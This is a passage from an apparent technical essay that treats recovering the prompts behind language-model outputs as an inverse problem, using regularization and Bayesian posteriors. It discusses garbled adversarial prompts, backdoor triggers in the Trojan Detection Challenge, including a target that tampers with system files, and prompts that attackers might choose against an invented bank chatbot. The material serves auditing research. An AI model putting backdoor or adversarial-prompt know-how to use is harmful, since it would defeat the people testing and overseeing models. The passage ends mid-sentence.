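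The last token matters most. Most pairs of neighboring tokens in a garbled prompt never occur together in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation fit together about as naturally as in ordinary text. One prompt contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a verdict on a film. Another contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues."

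Some of the other tokens have no effect, perhaps because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of the garbled prompts by an average of 2.6 tokens without changing the continuation. Almost half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or unusual characters, compared with a quarter of those that remained.

The remaining tokens range from keywords to fillers. Keywords have few substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Fillers have to be present, but hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace them. The tokens that looked important to the researchers had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly read these prompts once they see the continuation.

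These substitutions also give a rough idea of how large the solution set for an exact string can be. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token of the shortened prompts in turn with each of 10,000 common tokens. On average, 303 of the replacements for a token left the continuation unchanged, though half the tokens had 15 such substitutes or fewer. A shortened prompt has about eight tokens, so on average it has about 2,400 neighbors that differ in one token and produce the same text. This count leaves out rarer tokens, prompts with several changes and the ordinary prompts, so the full solution set must usually be much larger.

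Melamed and colleagues had earlier replaced each token in a prompt with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the distribution of responses. They found that garbled prompts were generally more sensitive to these replacements than ordinary prompts. The two findings don't conflict, because a replacement can change the probabilities considerably and still leave the greedy text the same. For the same reason, more prompts reproduce an exact string than an exact distribution.

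### When someone planted the true answer

For most unsafe responses, nobody can say which of the working prompts is the "true" one. One exception is a trojan, a hidden response that someone trains a model to give after a particular phrase, called the trigger. The person who planted the trigger knows what it is, so we can check whether a search recovers it or finds another prompt that works.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, made this comparison on a large scale. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup. The organizers trained Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was an odd but readable sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, and its target was a terminal command that tampers with system files. Contestants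 received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The contest scored two things. The attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted prompt. Recall measured how closely the submissions matched the planted triggers. If Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers for target i and Xᵢ is the set of submitted prompts, then

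recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the triggers y in Yᵢ and the maximum is over the prompts x in Xᵢ. Each planted trigger thus gets the score of the submission most similar to it.

The winning entry for the smaller model had a success rate of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. According to Maloyan and colleagues, randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers would have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by chance. The best contestants could therefore produce almost every target, but they recovered the triggers no better than random guessing would.

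The contestants failed despite advantages that a real investigator would rarely have. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, point out that contestants knew the exact harmful outputs and some of the triggers, and had the model's weights from before the tampering. They think detecting tampering is probably much easier than finding the precise trigger.

Maximum likelihood would reject most of the planted triggers even if the search were perfect. Straznickas and colleagues started searches at the triggers themselves, to see whether small changes would make the target more probable. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at the trigger in only about 33% of cases. In an earlier version, which the organizers had protected less well, it stayed in 5.5%. The remaining triggers in each version had a neighbor that made the target more probable.

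For evil twins, the data are a large sample of responses, and the true prompt has the best expected score because its KL divergence is zero and no prompt can go lower. The true prompt has no such advantage when the data are a single target string, and many other prompts may make that string more probable.

The contest also exposed some instability. Prompts for unrelated targets could be very close together, and one to three search steps from a planted trigger sometimes led to a prompt for a different target. Straznickas and colleagues elicited every target on their own computers, but their official scores were 97% and 98%. The organizers had processed the prompts in batches of a different size, and the resulting rounding differences broke some of them.

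Later research has not closed the gap for text targets. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the contest and reports a best recall only 0.027 above a random baseline of 0.14. It suggests that the gap between eliciting a target and recovering its trigger will widen in larger models, because they have more ways to encode a trigger, but does not test this.

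Richer data help identify the exact prompt. SODA, for example, recovered some exact triggers from logits, which can fit the planted trigger better than other prompts that produce the same text.

An auditor who has only the harmful text can prove that a model will produce it by finding a prompt that elicits it, but can't assume that this prompt is the one an attacker planted.

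## Can regularization single out one stable answer?

When many prompts fit the same output, an evaluator can get a single answer through regularization, which means deciding in advance which kinds of prompt to prefer. Latz writes that the most common form of regularization can "sometimes" turn an ill-posed problem into a well-posed one. For prompts it does so only in part, because a small change in the output can still change the answer abruptly.

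### Giving up some accuracy for stability

The best-known method is Tikhonov regularization, which Andrey Tikhonov published in 1963. Instead of looking for an x that fits the data y exactly, it minimizes

‖F(x) − y‖² + λ‖x‖².

The first term is the misfit, the squared distance between the data and the forward map's output F(x). The second is a penalty that grows with the size of x, weighted by λ. Someone who expects x to be near a particular value x₀ can penalize the distance from x₀ instead.

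In the two nearly parallel equations from the first section, changing one measurement from 2.001 to 2.002 moved the solution from (1, 1) to (0, 2). With λ = 0.01, the Tikhonov answer is about (0.997, 0.998) for both sets of data, and each unknown changes by less than 0.0003.

This works because the data determine the sum of the two unknowns well but their difference poorly. The penalty hardly affects the sum, but it pulls the difference almost to zero, because the squares of two numbers with a given sum add up to the least when the numbers are equal. The penalty also gives an answer when the lines are exactly parallel. If 1.001 becomes 1, the answer is about (0.998, 0.998), whether the original equations have infinitely many solutions or none.

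Regularization also introduces bias. If the true values are (1, 1), the answer is wrong by about 0.003 even when the data are perfect. If they are (0, 2), perfect data still give (0.997, 0.998), which is wrong by about 1 in each unknown. The method returns an answer near (1, 1) only because (1, 1) is smaller than (0, 2), and nothing in the data shows that the smaller answer is correct.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

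*Regularization of Inverse Problems* splits the total error into bias and error from noise in the data. Tikhonov regularization multiplies the noise by at most 1/√λ. In the example, that factor is at most 10 when λ = 0.01, compared with about 2,000 with no penalty. A smaller λ would reduce the bias but could amplify the noise more.

The discrepancy principle is a common way to choose λ. If the measurements are off by about δ, then even the true x misses them by about δ, so there is no reason to demand a closer fit. The principle therefore selects the largest λ that keeps the distance between F(x) and the data within a small multiple of δ, such as 1.5δ. With δ = 0.001, λ = 0.01 is too large, because its answers miss the data by about 0.007. The principle gives λ of about 0.002, and both sets of data then lead to answers within 0.001 of (1, 1).

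For linear problems, every positive λ gives exactly one minimizer, which depends continuously on the data, so the regularized problem meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. If the noise level δ shrinks to zero and λ shrinks too, but more slowly than δ², the minimizers converge to the smallest x that fits the exact data.

However, the convergence can be arbitrarily slow unless we assume something more about the true x. For unknowns such as a temperature profile, the error generally shrinks no faster than δ^(2/3) even under favorable assumptions, so a thousandfold reduction in noise reduces the error only a hundredfold. We also have to know the noise level, because no rule that chooses λ from the data alone can guarantee convergence if a problem is truly ill-posed, a theorem called the Bakushinskii veto. Such rules often work when the noise is random, according to *Regularization of Inverse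 Problems*, and the veto does not cover problems with finitely many unknowns.

### When the forward map is nonlinear

Language models are nonlinear, and regularization has weaker guarantees for nonlinear maps. For the equation x² = 1 with λ = 0.01, Tikhonov regularization minimizes (x² − 1)² + 0.01x², which has two equally good minimizers, 0.9975 and −0.9975. As the noise and λ go to zero, someone who picks either minimizer each time may get a sequence that keeps switching sign. That sequence doesn't converge, but its positive terms converge to 1 and its negative terms to −1.

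Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* that a minimizer exists under mild conditions. If the data converge, some subsequence of the minimizers converges to a minimizer for the limiting data. The whole sequence is guaranteed to converge only if that minimizer is unique.

Penalizing the distance from a first guess x₀ breaks the tie, but the answer depends on the guess. If x₀ is 0.001, the minimizer is close to 1, and if x₀ is −0.001, it is close to −1. The standard error bounds for nonlinear problems require x₀ to be fairly close to the solution.

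Kirisits and colleagues mention another option, estimating some feature of x instead of x itself. In the example, x² is stable although x is not. Recovering a prompt's family instead of its wording applies the same idea.

### Penalties for text

Unlike a number, a prompt has no magnitude to penalize, so evaluators have to choose another penalty, such as one on length. Melamed and colleagues suggest a length penalty for finding short prompts that imitate long ones, which would save money on services that charge by the token. A length penalty is less suitable for finding causes, because real system prompts can run to more than a thousand words.

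Another option is to use −log P(x), usually called a fluency penalty, to penalize prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Every token adds to this penalty, so short gibberish can receive a lower penalty than longer readable text. For example, a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 adds ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, so ten random tokens have a penalty of 108. If ordinary text adds 3 per token, a readable passage of 39 tokens has a penalty of 117. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this but removes the preference for short prompts.

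Evaluators can also restrict the vocabulary, for instance to tokens that occur in English text. This works like an infinite penalty on every prompt that contains any other token. Li and colleagues' investigator models, by contrast, tend to generate plausible prompts because of their training.

### The four prompts again

For the invented bank chatbot, the evaluator can pick the prompt x that minimizes

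−log P(target | x) − λ·log P(x),

where P(x) is the prior, the prompt's share of users' messages. The table gives this score for four weights, with the winning score in bold.

| Prompt | Misfit | Penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain request | 6.91 | 0.51 | 6.96 | 7.42 | 7.93 | **8.44** |
| B: paraphrase | 6.91 | 1.05 | 7.01 | 7.96 | 9.01 | 10.06 |
| C: role-play | 1.61 | 3.00 | 1.91 | **4.61** | **7.60** | 10.60 |
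| D: garbled string | 0.11 | 9.21 | **1.03** | 9.32 | 18.53 | 27.74 |

D wins for any λ below about 0.24, C wins from there up to about 2.13, and A wins for anything larger. B never wins, because it works exactly as well as A and is less common.

When the weight is 1, the score is the negative logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood, so the prompt with the lowest score is the one that produces the largest number of harmful responses in actual use. Statisticians call this prompt the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (Dashti and Stuart, 2013) describes the close connection between MAP estimates and Tikhonov regularization.

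The answer's stability depends on the gap between the two best scores. If every score is off by less than half that gap, the winner stays the same, as in the half-margin rule for hidden states. At λ = 1, C beats A by 2.81, so C still wins if each prompt's estimated target probability is within a factor of four of the true value. At λ = 2, the gap is only 0.32, so the estimates have to be within a factor of 1.17.

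At λ = 2, an update to the model that raised A's target probability from 0.001 to 0.0014 would therefore change the answer from C to A. The chatbot would have barely changed by most measures, but the evaluator would report a plain request instead of a role-play. The answer stays the same between thresholds and switches to a completely different prompt when one is crossed. A search over real prompts may have thousands of near-ties, so the gap between the best two will often be tiny.

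The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls the MAP estimate "an unstable quantity" because a small change in the data or the forward map can move it a long way. In an example from *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (2023), the MAP estimate jumps between two distant values as the measurement crosses zero. The average over the possible values moves smoothly there, but prompts such as a plain request and a role-play can't be averaged.

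*Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) proves that the MAP estimate depends continuously on the data under certain conditions, which are stricter than those for stability of the full posterior (the probability distribution over all the candidates). The two kinds of stability are largely independent. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part I* (2021) points out that two posteriors can be almost identical while their MAP estimates stay a fixed distance apart.

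### Choosing the weight for prompts

The discrepancy principle carries over to prompts if the evaluator can specify how good a fit must be. A threshold of 0.10 gives a tolerance of 2.3. The largest weights that keep the selected prompt's misfit within that tolerance are just under 2.13, and they select C. C is also the most common prompt in the solution set for that threshold, so setting the weight and setting the threshold seem to be two ways of making the same choice.

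They don't always agree. Suppose a fifth prompt, E, took 8 percentage points from A's share of messages and produced the target with probability 0.02. At a threshold of 0.01, the solution set would be C, D and E, and E would be the most common of them. But no value of λ selects E, because any λ large enough for E to beat C is also large enough for A to beat both. An evaluator who wants the most common prompt that works well enough should set a threshold and search for that prompt directly, because adjusting λ can miss it.

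Some versions of the discrepancy principle also require the misfit not to be too small, and then there may be no suitable weight. With the original four prompts, the winner's misfit can only be 0.11, 1.61 or 6.91, so no weight could satisfy a rule that required a misfit between 3 and 4.5. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* warns that this can happen in nonlinear problems generally. *Convergence results and low order rates for nonlinear Tikhonov regularization* (2019) uses a form of the principle designed for misfits that jump as the weight changes.

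The principle is useful for identification because the prompt that was really used has a misfit above zero, and other prompts may well have a lower one, as happened with most of the planted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge. A search that minimizes the misfit misses such triggers. An investigator could instead run many known prompts through the model, record the probability it assigns to its own responses, and treat that as the normal level of misfit.

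### A fluency penalty on evil twins

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty or a restricted vocabulary would improve their search for evil twins. For each of 100 prompts, they ran the search with each change separately and with neither, then compared the KL divergences from the original prompt. The restricted vocabulary included only tokens found in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens.

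The fluency penalty made the results worse. The penalized search got closer to the original than the unpenalized one for only 30% of the prompts. The smaller vocabulary did better for 56%, which could be chance with 100 prompts. Both changes made the prompts look less strange, but many were still garbled, including one from the penalized search that ends "when atomic weapons född used".

Comparing the two searches on a single prompt can mislead, because they often started from different prompts among the several that GPT-4 had guessed. In the example just quoted, where the original prompt was "When were atomic weapons first used?", the penalized search started at a divergence of 6.3 and reached 0.7, while the unpenalized search started at 28.3 and reached 4.4. Such differences in starting point should mostly average out over 100 prompts, so the 30% figure is more reliable.

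It would be natural to conclude that readable prompts simply can't match the original's behavior as closely as garbled ones. That can't be right, because the original is itself readable and has a divergence of zero. Let γ be the weight of the fluency penalty when the misfit is averaged over the responses. (The paper prints this term with the wrong sign, but its description and results make the intention clear.) A perfect search over all prompts would find one that scores at least as well as the original x*, so its estimated divergence could be at most

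γ · (−log P(x*)).

Melamed and colleagues used γ = 0.05. For the original prompt "I started eating healthier.", the penalized search ended at 26.7. Even if that prompt had been ten completely random tokens, its −log P would be about 104, and the bound would be 5.2. The penalty can therefore account for only a small part of the 26.7. The rest must come from the search, which changes one token at a time and keeps the number of tokens fixed. The unpenalized search did hardly better on this prompt, ending at 23.9.

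Their weight was also five times the one that gives the Bayesian MAP estimate. They averaged the misfit over 100 responses, so γ = 0.05 corresponds to λ = 5 when the misfits are summed. The MAP estimate requires γ = 0.01, which was the smallest of the four weights they tried in a separate analysis. In that analysis too, they found that more readable prompts matched less well.

*ADAPT* (2026) suggests that a fluency penalty might also smooth out the narrow valleys where a search gets stuck on gibberish. The results for evil twins show no sign of this, at least at the penalty weight Melamed and colleagues chose.

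### Preferences and blind spots

An explicit penalty lets other people see and dispute the evaluator's priorities. A bank that wants to know what its customers might stumble on has little use for D, the answer it would get without a penalty. Leaving out the penalty doesn't make a search neutral either. In physics, stopping an iterative search early is a form of regularization, with the number of steps playing the role of λ. A prompt search that starts from GPT-4's guess and stops after 50 or 100 steps probably also favors prompts near its starting point.

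One argument against regularization is that it can miss real failures outside the region it prefers. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon can also have low probability under a language model. A fluency penalty may therefore exclude messages that real users send. The English-only vocabulary suited Melamed and colleagues, whose prompts and responses were all in English, but a bank with Russian-speaking customers that used one would miss every failure that only a Russian message can trigger.

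Attackers are a harder case because they look for unusual prompts on purpose and can share what they find. A prior based on last month's messages gives D very little weight. If D spread online until it made up a little over 1% of messages, it would overtake C at λ = 1 and become the main source of harmful responses. To find such a prompt before it spreads, an evaluator has to search with little or no fluency penalty, or base the penalty on what attackers are likely to write.

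## Is a probability distribution over prompts a well-posed answer?

Regularization gives an evaluator one prompt, and a small change in the output can replace it with a completely different one. The Bayesian approach instead gives every candidate prompt a probability. Dashti and Stuart define the solution of an inverse problem as this whole distribution, the posterior. For a prompt x and a target output y, Bayes' theorem gives

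P(x | y) = π(x)·L(x) / Z, where Z = Σ π(x)·L(x).

Here π(x) is the prompt's prior probability, and the likelihood L(x) is the probability that the prompt produces y. The evidence Z is the sum of π(x)·L(x) over all prompts, which is the total probability of the target when prompts come from the prior. For the invented bank chatbot, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
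|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain request | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00060 | 0.054 |
| B: paraphrase | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.032 |
| C: role-play | 0.0499 | 0.20 | 0.00998 | 0.906 |
| D: garbled string | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 0.01102 | 1 |

A distribution over prompts can change gradually even when the single selected prompt switches. In the previous section, with λ = 2, raising A's target probability from 0.001 to 0.0014 changed the selected prompt from C to A. The same scores correspond to a distribution with weights π(x)²·L(x), in which this update raises A from 37% to 45% and lowers C from 51% to 44%. A still overtakes C, but an evaluator who reports both percentages would report similar results before and after the update.

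The ambiguity between A and B remains. They have the same likelihood, so they keep their prior odds of 12 to 7. The classical problem therefore has no unique solution, whereas the Bayesian problem has a unique answer, which is a distribution that divides its probability between A and B.

### Two versions of well-posedness

Stuart, in *Inverse problems*, carried Hadamard's conditions over to posteriors in 2010. As Latz states the definition, the posterior must exist, be unique and be locally Lipschitz, moving by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the data. Stuart measured the movement by the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q over prompts is

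H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²).

The Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1, like total variation, but is more sensitive to changes in the probability of rare prompts. If one prompt has probability 1 and 0.0001 of that moves to a prompt that had probability 0, the total variation is 0.0001 and the Hellinger distance is about 0.007.

Latz considers the Lipschitz condition stricter than most applications need. In one of Latz's examples, the data are the cube of a noisy measurement, so the analyst must take a cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. Near zero, making a change in the data a thousand times smaller makes the posterior's movement only ten times smaller. No fixed multiple of the change can therefore bound the movement, although the movement still shrinks to zero as the change does. Latz therefore requires only existence, uniqueness and continuity, and lets the analyst choose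 how to measure the distance between posteriors.

Total variation and Hellinger distance suit questions such as how probable it is that the prompt was a role-play, because two posteriors that are close in either distance give every group of prompts similar probabilities. But in both, moving probability from a request to its paraphrase counts as much as moving the same amount to gibberish. The Wasserstein distance, which Latz also covers, depends on how far the probability has to move. To use it, an evaluator needs a distance between prompts, such as edit distance.

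Latz proves that the posterior is well-posed in both total variation and Hellinger distance under four conditions:

1. Every observation has a positive probability density under every candidate input.
2. The likelihood has a finite average over the prior.
3. One function with a finite average over the prior is at least as large as the likelihood, whatever the observation.
4. For each input, the likelihood varies continuously with the observation.

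The analyst can often check these conditions without knowing how the forward map works, so they suit black-box models. If the observation is a finite list of numbers with ordinary Gaussian noise, all four hold for any measurable forward map and any prior. The map can jump as its input changes, which Latz demonstrates with a tiny neural network that outputs only 0 or 1. Without a prior, such noise makes the problem ill-posed, as explained in the first section. Latz republished the paper in 2023 as *Bayesian Inverse Problems Are Usually Well-Posed*.

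Noisy hidden states fit this description. Suppose two equally common prompts have states at 0 and 1 on a line, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As the observed state moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the nearest prompt switches from the first to the second, while the first prompt's posterior probability falls from 73% to 27%. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the posterior would still be continuous, but the same movement would take the first prompt from almost certain to almost impossible.

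The fourth condition holds automatically for sampled text, just as continuity did for prompts, so a useful guarantee has to limit how much the posterior can change.

### How far the posterior can move

With finitely many prompts, Bayes' theorem gives exactly one posterior whenever Z is positive. Suppose every likelihood then changes by at most δ, from L(x) to L′(x), and the new evidence Z′ is positive too. The cause might be an update to the model, a different grader or sampling error. Each prompt's posterior probability changes by at most

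π(x)·|L(x) − L′(x)| / Z + π(x)·L′(x)·|1/Z − 1/Z′|.

Summed over all prompts, the first term is at most δ/Z. The second adds up to Z′·|1/Z − 1/Z′|, which equals |Z − Z′|/Z. This is also at most δ/Z, because Z and Z′ are averages of the likelihoods. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, so

total variation ≤ δ/Z.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) gives a more general bound that replaces δ with the average change, weighted by the prior. An error in a rare prompt's likelihood therefore has little effect on the posterior. If D worked 45% of the time instead of 90%, the posterior would move by at most 0.004.

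For the bank chatbot, an error of 0.001 in every likelihood can move the posterior by at most 0.001/0.01102, or 0.091. If A and B stopped working altogether, their likelihoods would each fall by 0.001 and the posterior would move by 0.086, which is close to this limit.

The same error changes the posterior more when the behavior is rarer. If every prompt produced the behavior a thousand times less often, the posterior would be the same, but Z would be about 0.000011. An error of 0.001 could then change the posterior completely. The evaluator would have to know each likelihood to within about 0.0000001 to guarantee the posterior to within one percentage point. The problem is still well-posed, because Z is positive, but it is ill-conditioned.

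The posterior is this sensitive only to absolute errors in the likelihoods. If every likelihood is within 10% of its true value, the average error is at most 0.1·Z, so Z cancels and the posterior moves by at most 0.1, however rare the behavior is. An evaluator with the model's weights can usually calculate the probability of an exact string that accurately, but estimating a likelihood by counting harmful responses is often too imprecise, because a thousand responses will probably include no example of a one-in-a-million behavior.

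Z alone can also mislead because it depends on the scale of the likelihoods. Multiplying every likelihood by the same constant changes Z but not the posterior (Cvetković and Lie, 2025, *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*). An exact 100-token response may be extremely improbable under every prompt, so its Z is tiny whether or not the prompts differ in how likely they make it. Sprungk removes the effect of scale by setting the largest likelihood to 1. For the bank chatbot, this means dividing by 0.90, which gives a rescaled Z of 0.0122. A small rescaled Z means that the prompts that work best are rare.

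### Changing the prior

The results so far all use the same prior. A posterior that is stable when the data change can still depend heavily on the evaluator's choice of prior. The table shows the posterior under the original prior and three alternatives.

| Prior | Z | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01102 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.906 | 0.008 |
| 10 percentage points move from A to B | 0.01102 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.906 | 0.008 |
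| C falls to 0.04 and D rises to 0.01 | 0.01795 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.446 | 0.501 |
| 1% of all messages become D | 0.01991 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.496 | 0.457 |

In the third row, about one percentage point of the prior moves from C to D, and D becomes the most probable prompt. The prior changes by 0.0099 in total variation and the posterior by 0.49, about 50 times as much.

Sprungk proves that the posterior changes by at most 2/Z times the change in the prior, with Z rescaled as above. Here that bound is 1.6, which is too large to rule anything out. A sharper bound by Cvetković and Lie, which uses the Z from both priors, gives 0.69.

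Cvetković and Lie also prove lower bounds, and conclude that posteriors will generally become more sensitive as Z falls towards zero. But when two priors give the same Z, their lower bound is the change in the prior multiplied by the ratio of the smallest likelihood to Z. Z is an average of the likelihoods, so this ratio can't exceed 1, and in that case the bound can't show that the posterior changes more than the prior. In the second row of the table, for example, ten percentage points of the prior move from A to B, but the posterior moves by only 0.9 of a point, exactly the minimum under the lower bound. The evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how many customers use each wording of the plain request, but has to know how many send D.

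The third row looks less fragile in terms of odds, because the prior odds of D against C rose by the same factor as the posterior odds. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by 4.5, the ratio of the likelihoods, so when the prior odds rose from 1:499 to 1:4, a factor of about 125, the posterior odds did too. The change in the prior was small in total variation only because D was so rare. A modest amount of data is enough to distinguish the two priors in practice. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten copies of D if its share were 0.01, but most likely none if its share were 0.0001.

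More responses from the same hidden prompt also help, provided the prior gives the true prompt some probability. If D is the hidden prompt, harmful responses will keep coming, and after five in a row D is more probable than C even under the original prior. In the long run the evidence overwhelms the prior. But Sprungk points out that an arbitrarily small change to the prior can remove the truth from it, and more data then increase the disagreement between the two posteriors. Suppose a second evaluator leaves D out and adds its 0.0001 to C. After ten harmful responses in a row, the first evaluator is 99.98% sure of D, and the second is almost equally sure of C. The total variation distance between their distributions has grown from 0.0001 to almost 1.

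An evaluator who is unsure of the prior can report a range of posteriors. A common method described by Sprungk keeps most of the prior and lets a small share of the probability be distributed in any way. If the evaluator trusts the original prior for 99% of messages, C's posterior probability lies between 50% and 92%, and D's between 0.7% and 46%. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where the uncertain 1% is all D. C stays more probable than D throughout this range. C falls behind D in the third row because that prior takes D's extra share from C alone, which this method does not allow.

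### Brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) report that Bayesian inference on continuous data can be brittle, meaning that two analysts with arbitrarily similar models can reach opposite conclusions from the same observations.

They describe Bayesian methods as robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands on heads while the others are fair. If a coin from the bag lands on heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or 0.91. If the other coins actually land on heads 49% of the time, but the analyst believes that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins, the analyst calculates 0.91 when the correct probability is 0.93.

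Prompts and responses are also finite in number, but there are so many possible responses that much the same thing can happen. Suppose a model gives a particular 100-token response a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under each of several equally common prompts, and an update raises this to 10⁻⁵⁰ for one of them. The update changes the distribution over responses to that prompt by about 10⁻⁵⁰ in total variation, far too little for any test to detect. Yet an evaluator who sees the response and uses the updated model to infer the prompt will be almost certain that it was this one.

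Sprungk argues that brittleness does not contradict the stability bounds, because Owhadi and colleagues compare models by their distributions over all possible data, while the bounds compare likelihoods for the observed data. In the example, δ is about 10⁻⁵⁰ and Z is 10⁻⁶⁰, so δ/Z is about 10¹⁰ and the bound guarantees nothing. An investigator working from an exact response should therefore calculate the likelihoods with the same version of the model that produced it. A broader target, such as any response that explains how to take over an account, is less fragile because its Z is much larger.

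Owhadi and colleagues also show that when an analyst knows only a few statistics of the prior, the priors that match them can, under mild assumptions, lead to almost any conclusion. Suppose the bank knows only that 5% of messages are either C or D and the rest are A or B. D's posterior probability could then be anything from zero, if all of the 5% are C, to 98%, if all of them are D. Sprungk rightly replies that this isn't instability in the usual sense, because two priors can share the same statistics and still be far apart, but this doesn't help an evaluator who has only the statistics.

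In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi and colleagues call learning and robustness "antagonistic properties". The bank example shows why. If all four prompts worked equally well, the posterior would equal the prior and errors in the prior would not grow, but the evaluator would learn nothing from the output. The output raises the probability of C from 5% to 91% only because C works 200 times as well as A and B. Such large differences also magnify any error in the prior probabilities of the prompts that work best.

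### Greedy decoding

Everything so far assumes that the model samples its responses. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one response, so the likelihood is 1 if that response is the target and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the prompts that produce the target and divided by Z, their total prior probability. Latz calls such noise-free problems degenerate. They violate the first of the four conditions because some inputs cannot produce some observations.

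The posterior does not exist if no prompt with positive prior probability produces the target, because Z is then zero and Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero. This could happen because the target is one of the long responses that no prompt can produce, or because the evaluator's prior leaves out the prompts that work.

Greedy decoding can also make the posterior jump. Suppose C and D are the only prompts, with priors rescaled to 0.998 and 0.002, and both produce a one-token target. With C, the target's logit is only 0.001 above the runner-up's. The posterior probability of C is 0.998. If a rounding difference puts the runner-up 0.001 ahead, C's likelihood drops from 1 to 0 and D becomes certain. The change in likelihood, δ, is 1, so δ/Z is too large to limit the change in the posterior. If the model sampled between the same two tokens at a temperature of 1, C's likelihood would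 fall only from 0.50025 to 0.49975 and the posterior would hardly move.

Latz shows a similar effect with numerical data that are rounded down to a whole number before entering the likelihood. The posterior stays the same between whole numbers and jumps when the data reach the next one. Rounding differences broke some prompts in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which suggests that such near-ties between tokens occur in practice. An investigator can reduce the problem by calculating the target's probability at a positive temperature, even if the deployed system decodes greedily. The resulting posterior is smoother, but it describes a slightly different system.

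Zero-or-one likelihoods make the prior matter less in one respect. Cvetković and Lie give an example in which two different priors lead to the same posterior. For prompts, this happens when the priors differ only in how they divide probability among prompts that never produce the target. If every likelihood is positive, different priors always lead to different posteriors.

### Whose prompts should the prior describe?

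The mathematics does not determine which prior is right. Three natural candidates are the distributions of ordinary text, messages users send, and prompts attackers would choose.

A language model trained on web text is a convenient prior, because an evaluator can use it to calculate the probability of any prompt and to generate new ones. The fluency penalty in the previous section uses such a prior. But web text consists largely of articles, forum posts and code, while a bank's customers write short questions about their accounts. With this prior, the evaluator can learn which readable texts could have led to the output, but not how often anyone sends them.

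A prior based on user traffic has a more concrete meaning. Of a million messages to the bank's chatbot, about 11,020 would lead to the harmful response: about 9,980 from C, 600 from A, 350 from B and 90 from D. Dividing these counts by 11,020 gives the posterior, so the bank could check it against its logs. This is the natural prior for a developer who wants to know which fix would prevent the most harm, and for an investigator who knows only that the prompt came from an ordinary user. An investigator who knows more, such as which account sent the message, should use a narrower prior.

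Before release there is no traffic for the new model, so the evaluator has to use traffic from an earlier model or a similar product. Physicists have a related problem when they can't observe the unknown directly. Zhao, Jia and Zhou (2026), in *Learning Informative Prior with Infinite-Dimensional Continuous Normalizing Flow for Bayesian Inverse Problem*, learn priors from past cases, using either examples of the unknown or indirect measurements of it. They expect a learned prior to help most when the new data contain little information. A developer with old logs has direct examples of prompts. An outside evaluator who has only responses would have to use the indirect approach, and the prior would then depend on another uncertain inversion.

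Attackers are harder to describe with a fixed prior, because they choose prompts by how likely each one is to produce the behavior. An attacker who knew all four prompts and cared only about success would always send D, which is also the maximum-likelihood answer. The evaluator then needs to know how well the best available prompt works, and ordinary users' habits are irrelevant.

An attacker's choices also change when the developer responds. Suppose the bank blocks D. If the people who sent it gave up, the bank could remove D from the prior and calculate a new posterior for the remaining prompts. But determined attackers would switch to C, or to a prompt nobody has sent before, which has zero probability in a prior based on last month's traffic.

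## Do behavior elicitation methods sample from that distribution?

The bank example has only four prompts, but a real model accepts too many to list. To use a posterior over real prompts, an evaluator therefore needs a sampler, which is a procedure that draws prompts with the probabilities the posterior assigns them. Most methods for finding prompts are not samplers, because they favor prompts that reliably produce the behavior more strongly than the posterior does. This suits a search for demonstrations of a failure, since a prompt that works once in a thousand tries is a poor demonstration. But the prompts found this way are weak evidence about which prompts are usually responsible when the behavior occurs.

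### How an investigator learns to write prompts

Li and colleagues train a language model, the investigator, to read a target response y and write a prompt x that produces it. Let q(x | y) be the probability that the investigator writes x. Training maximizes the average, over the investigator's own prompts, of

log P(y | x) − β₁·log q(x | y) + β₂·log P(x).

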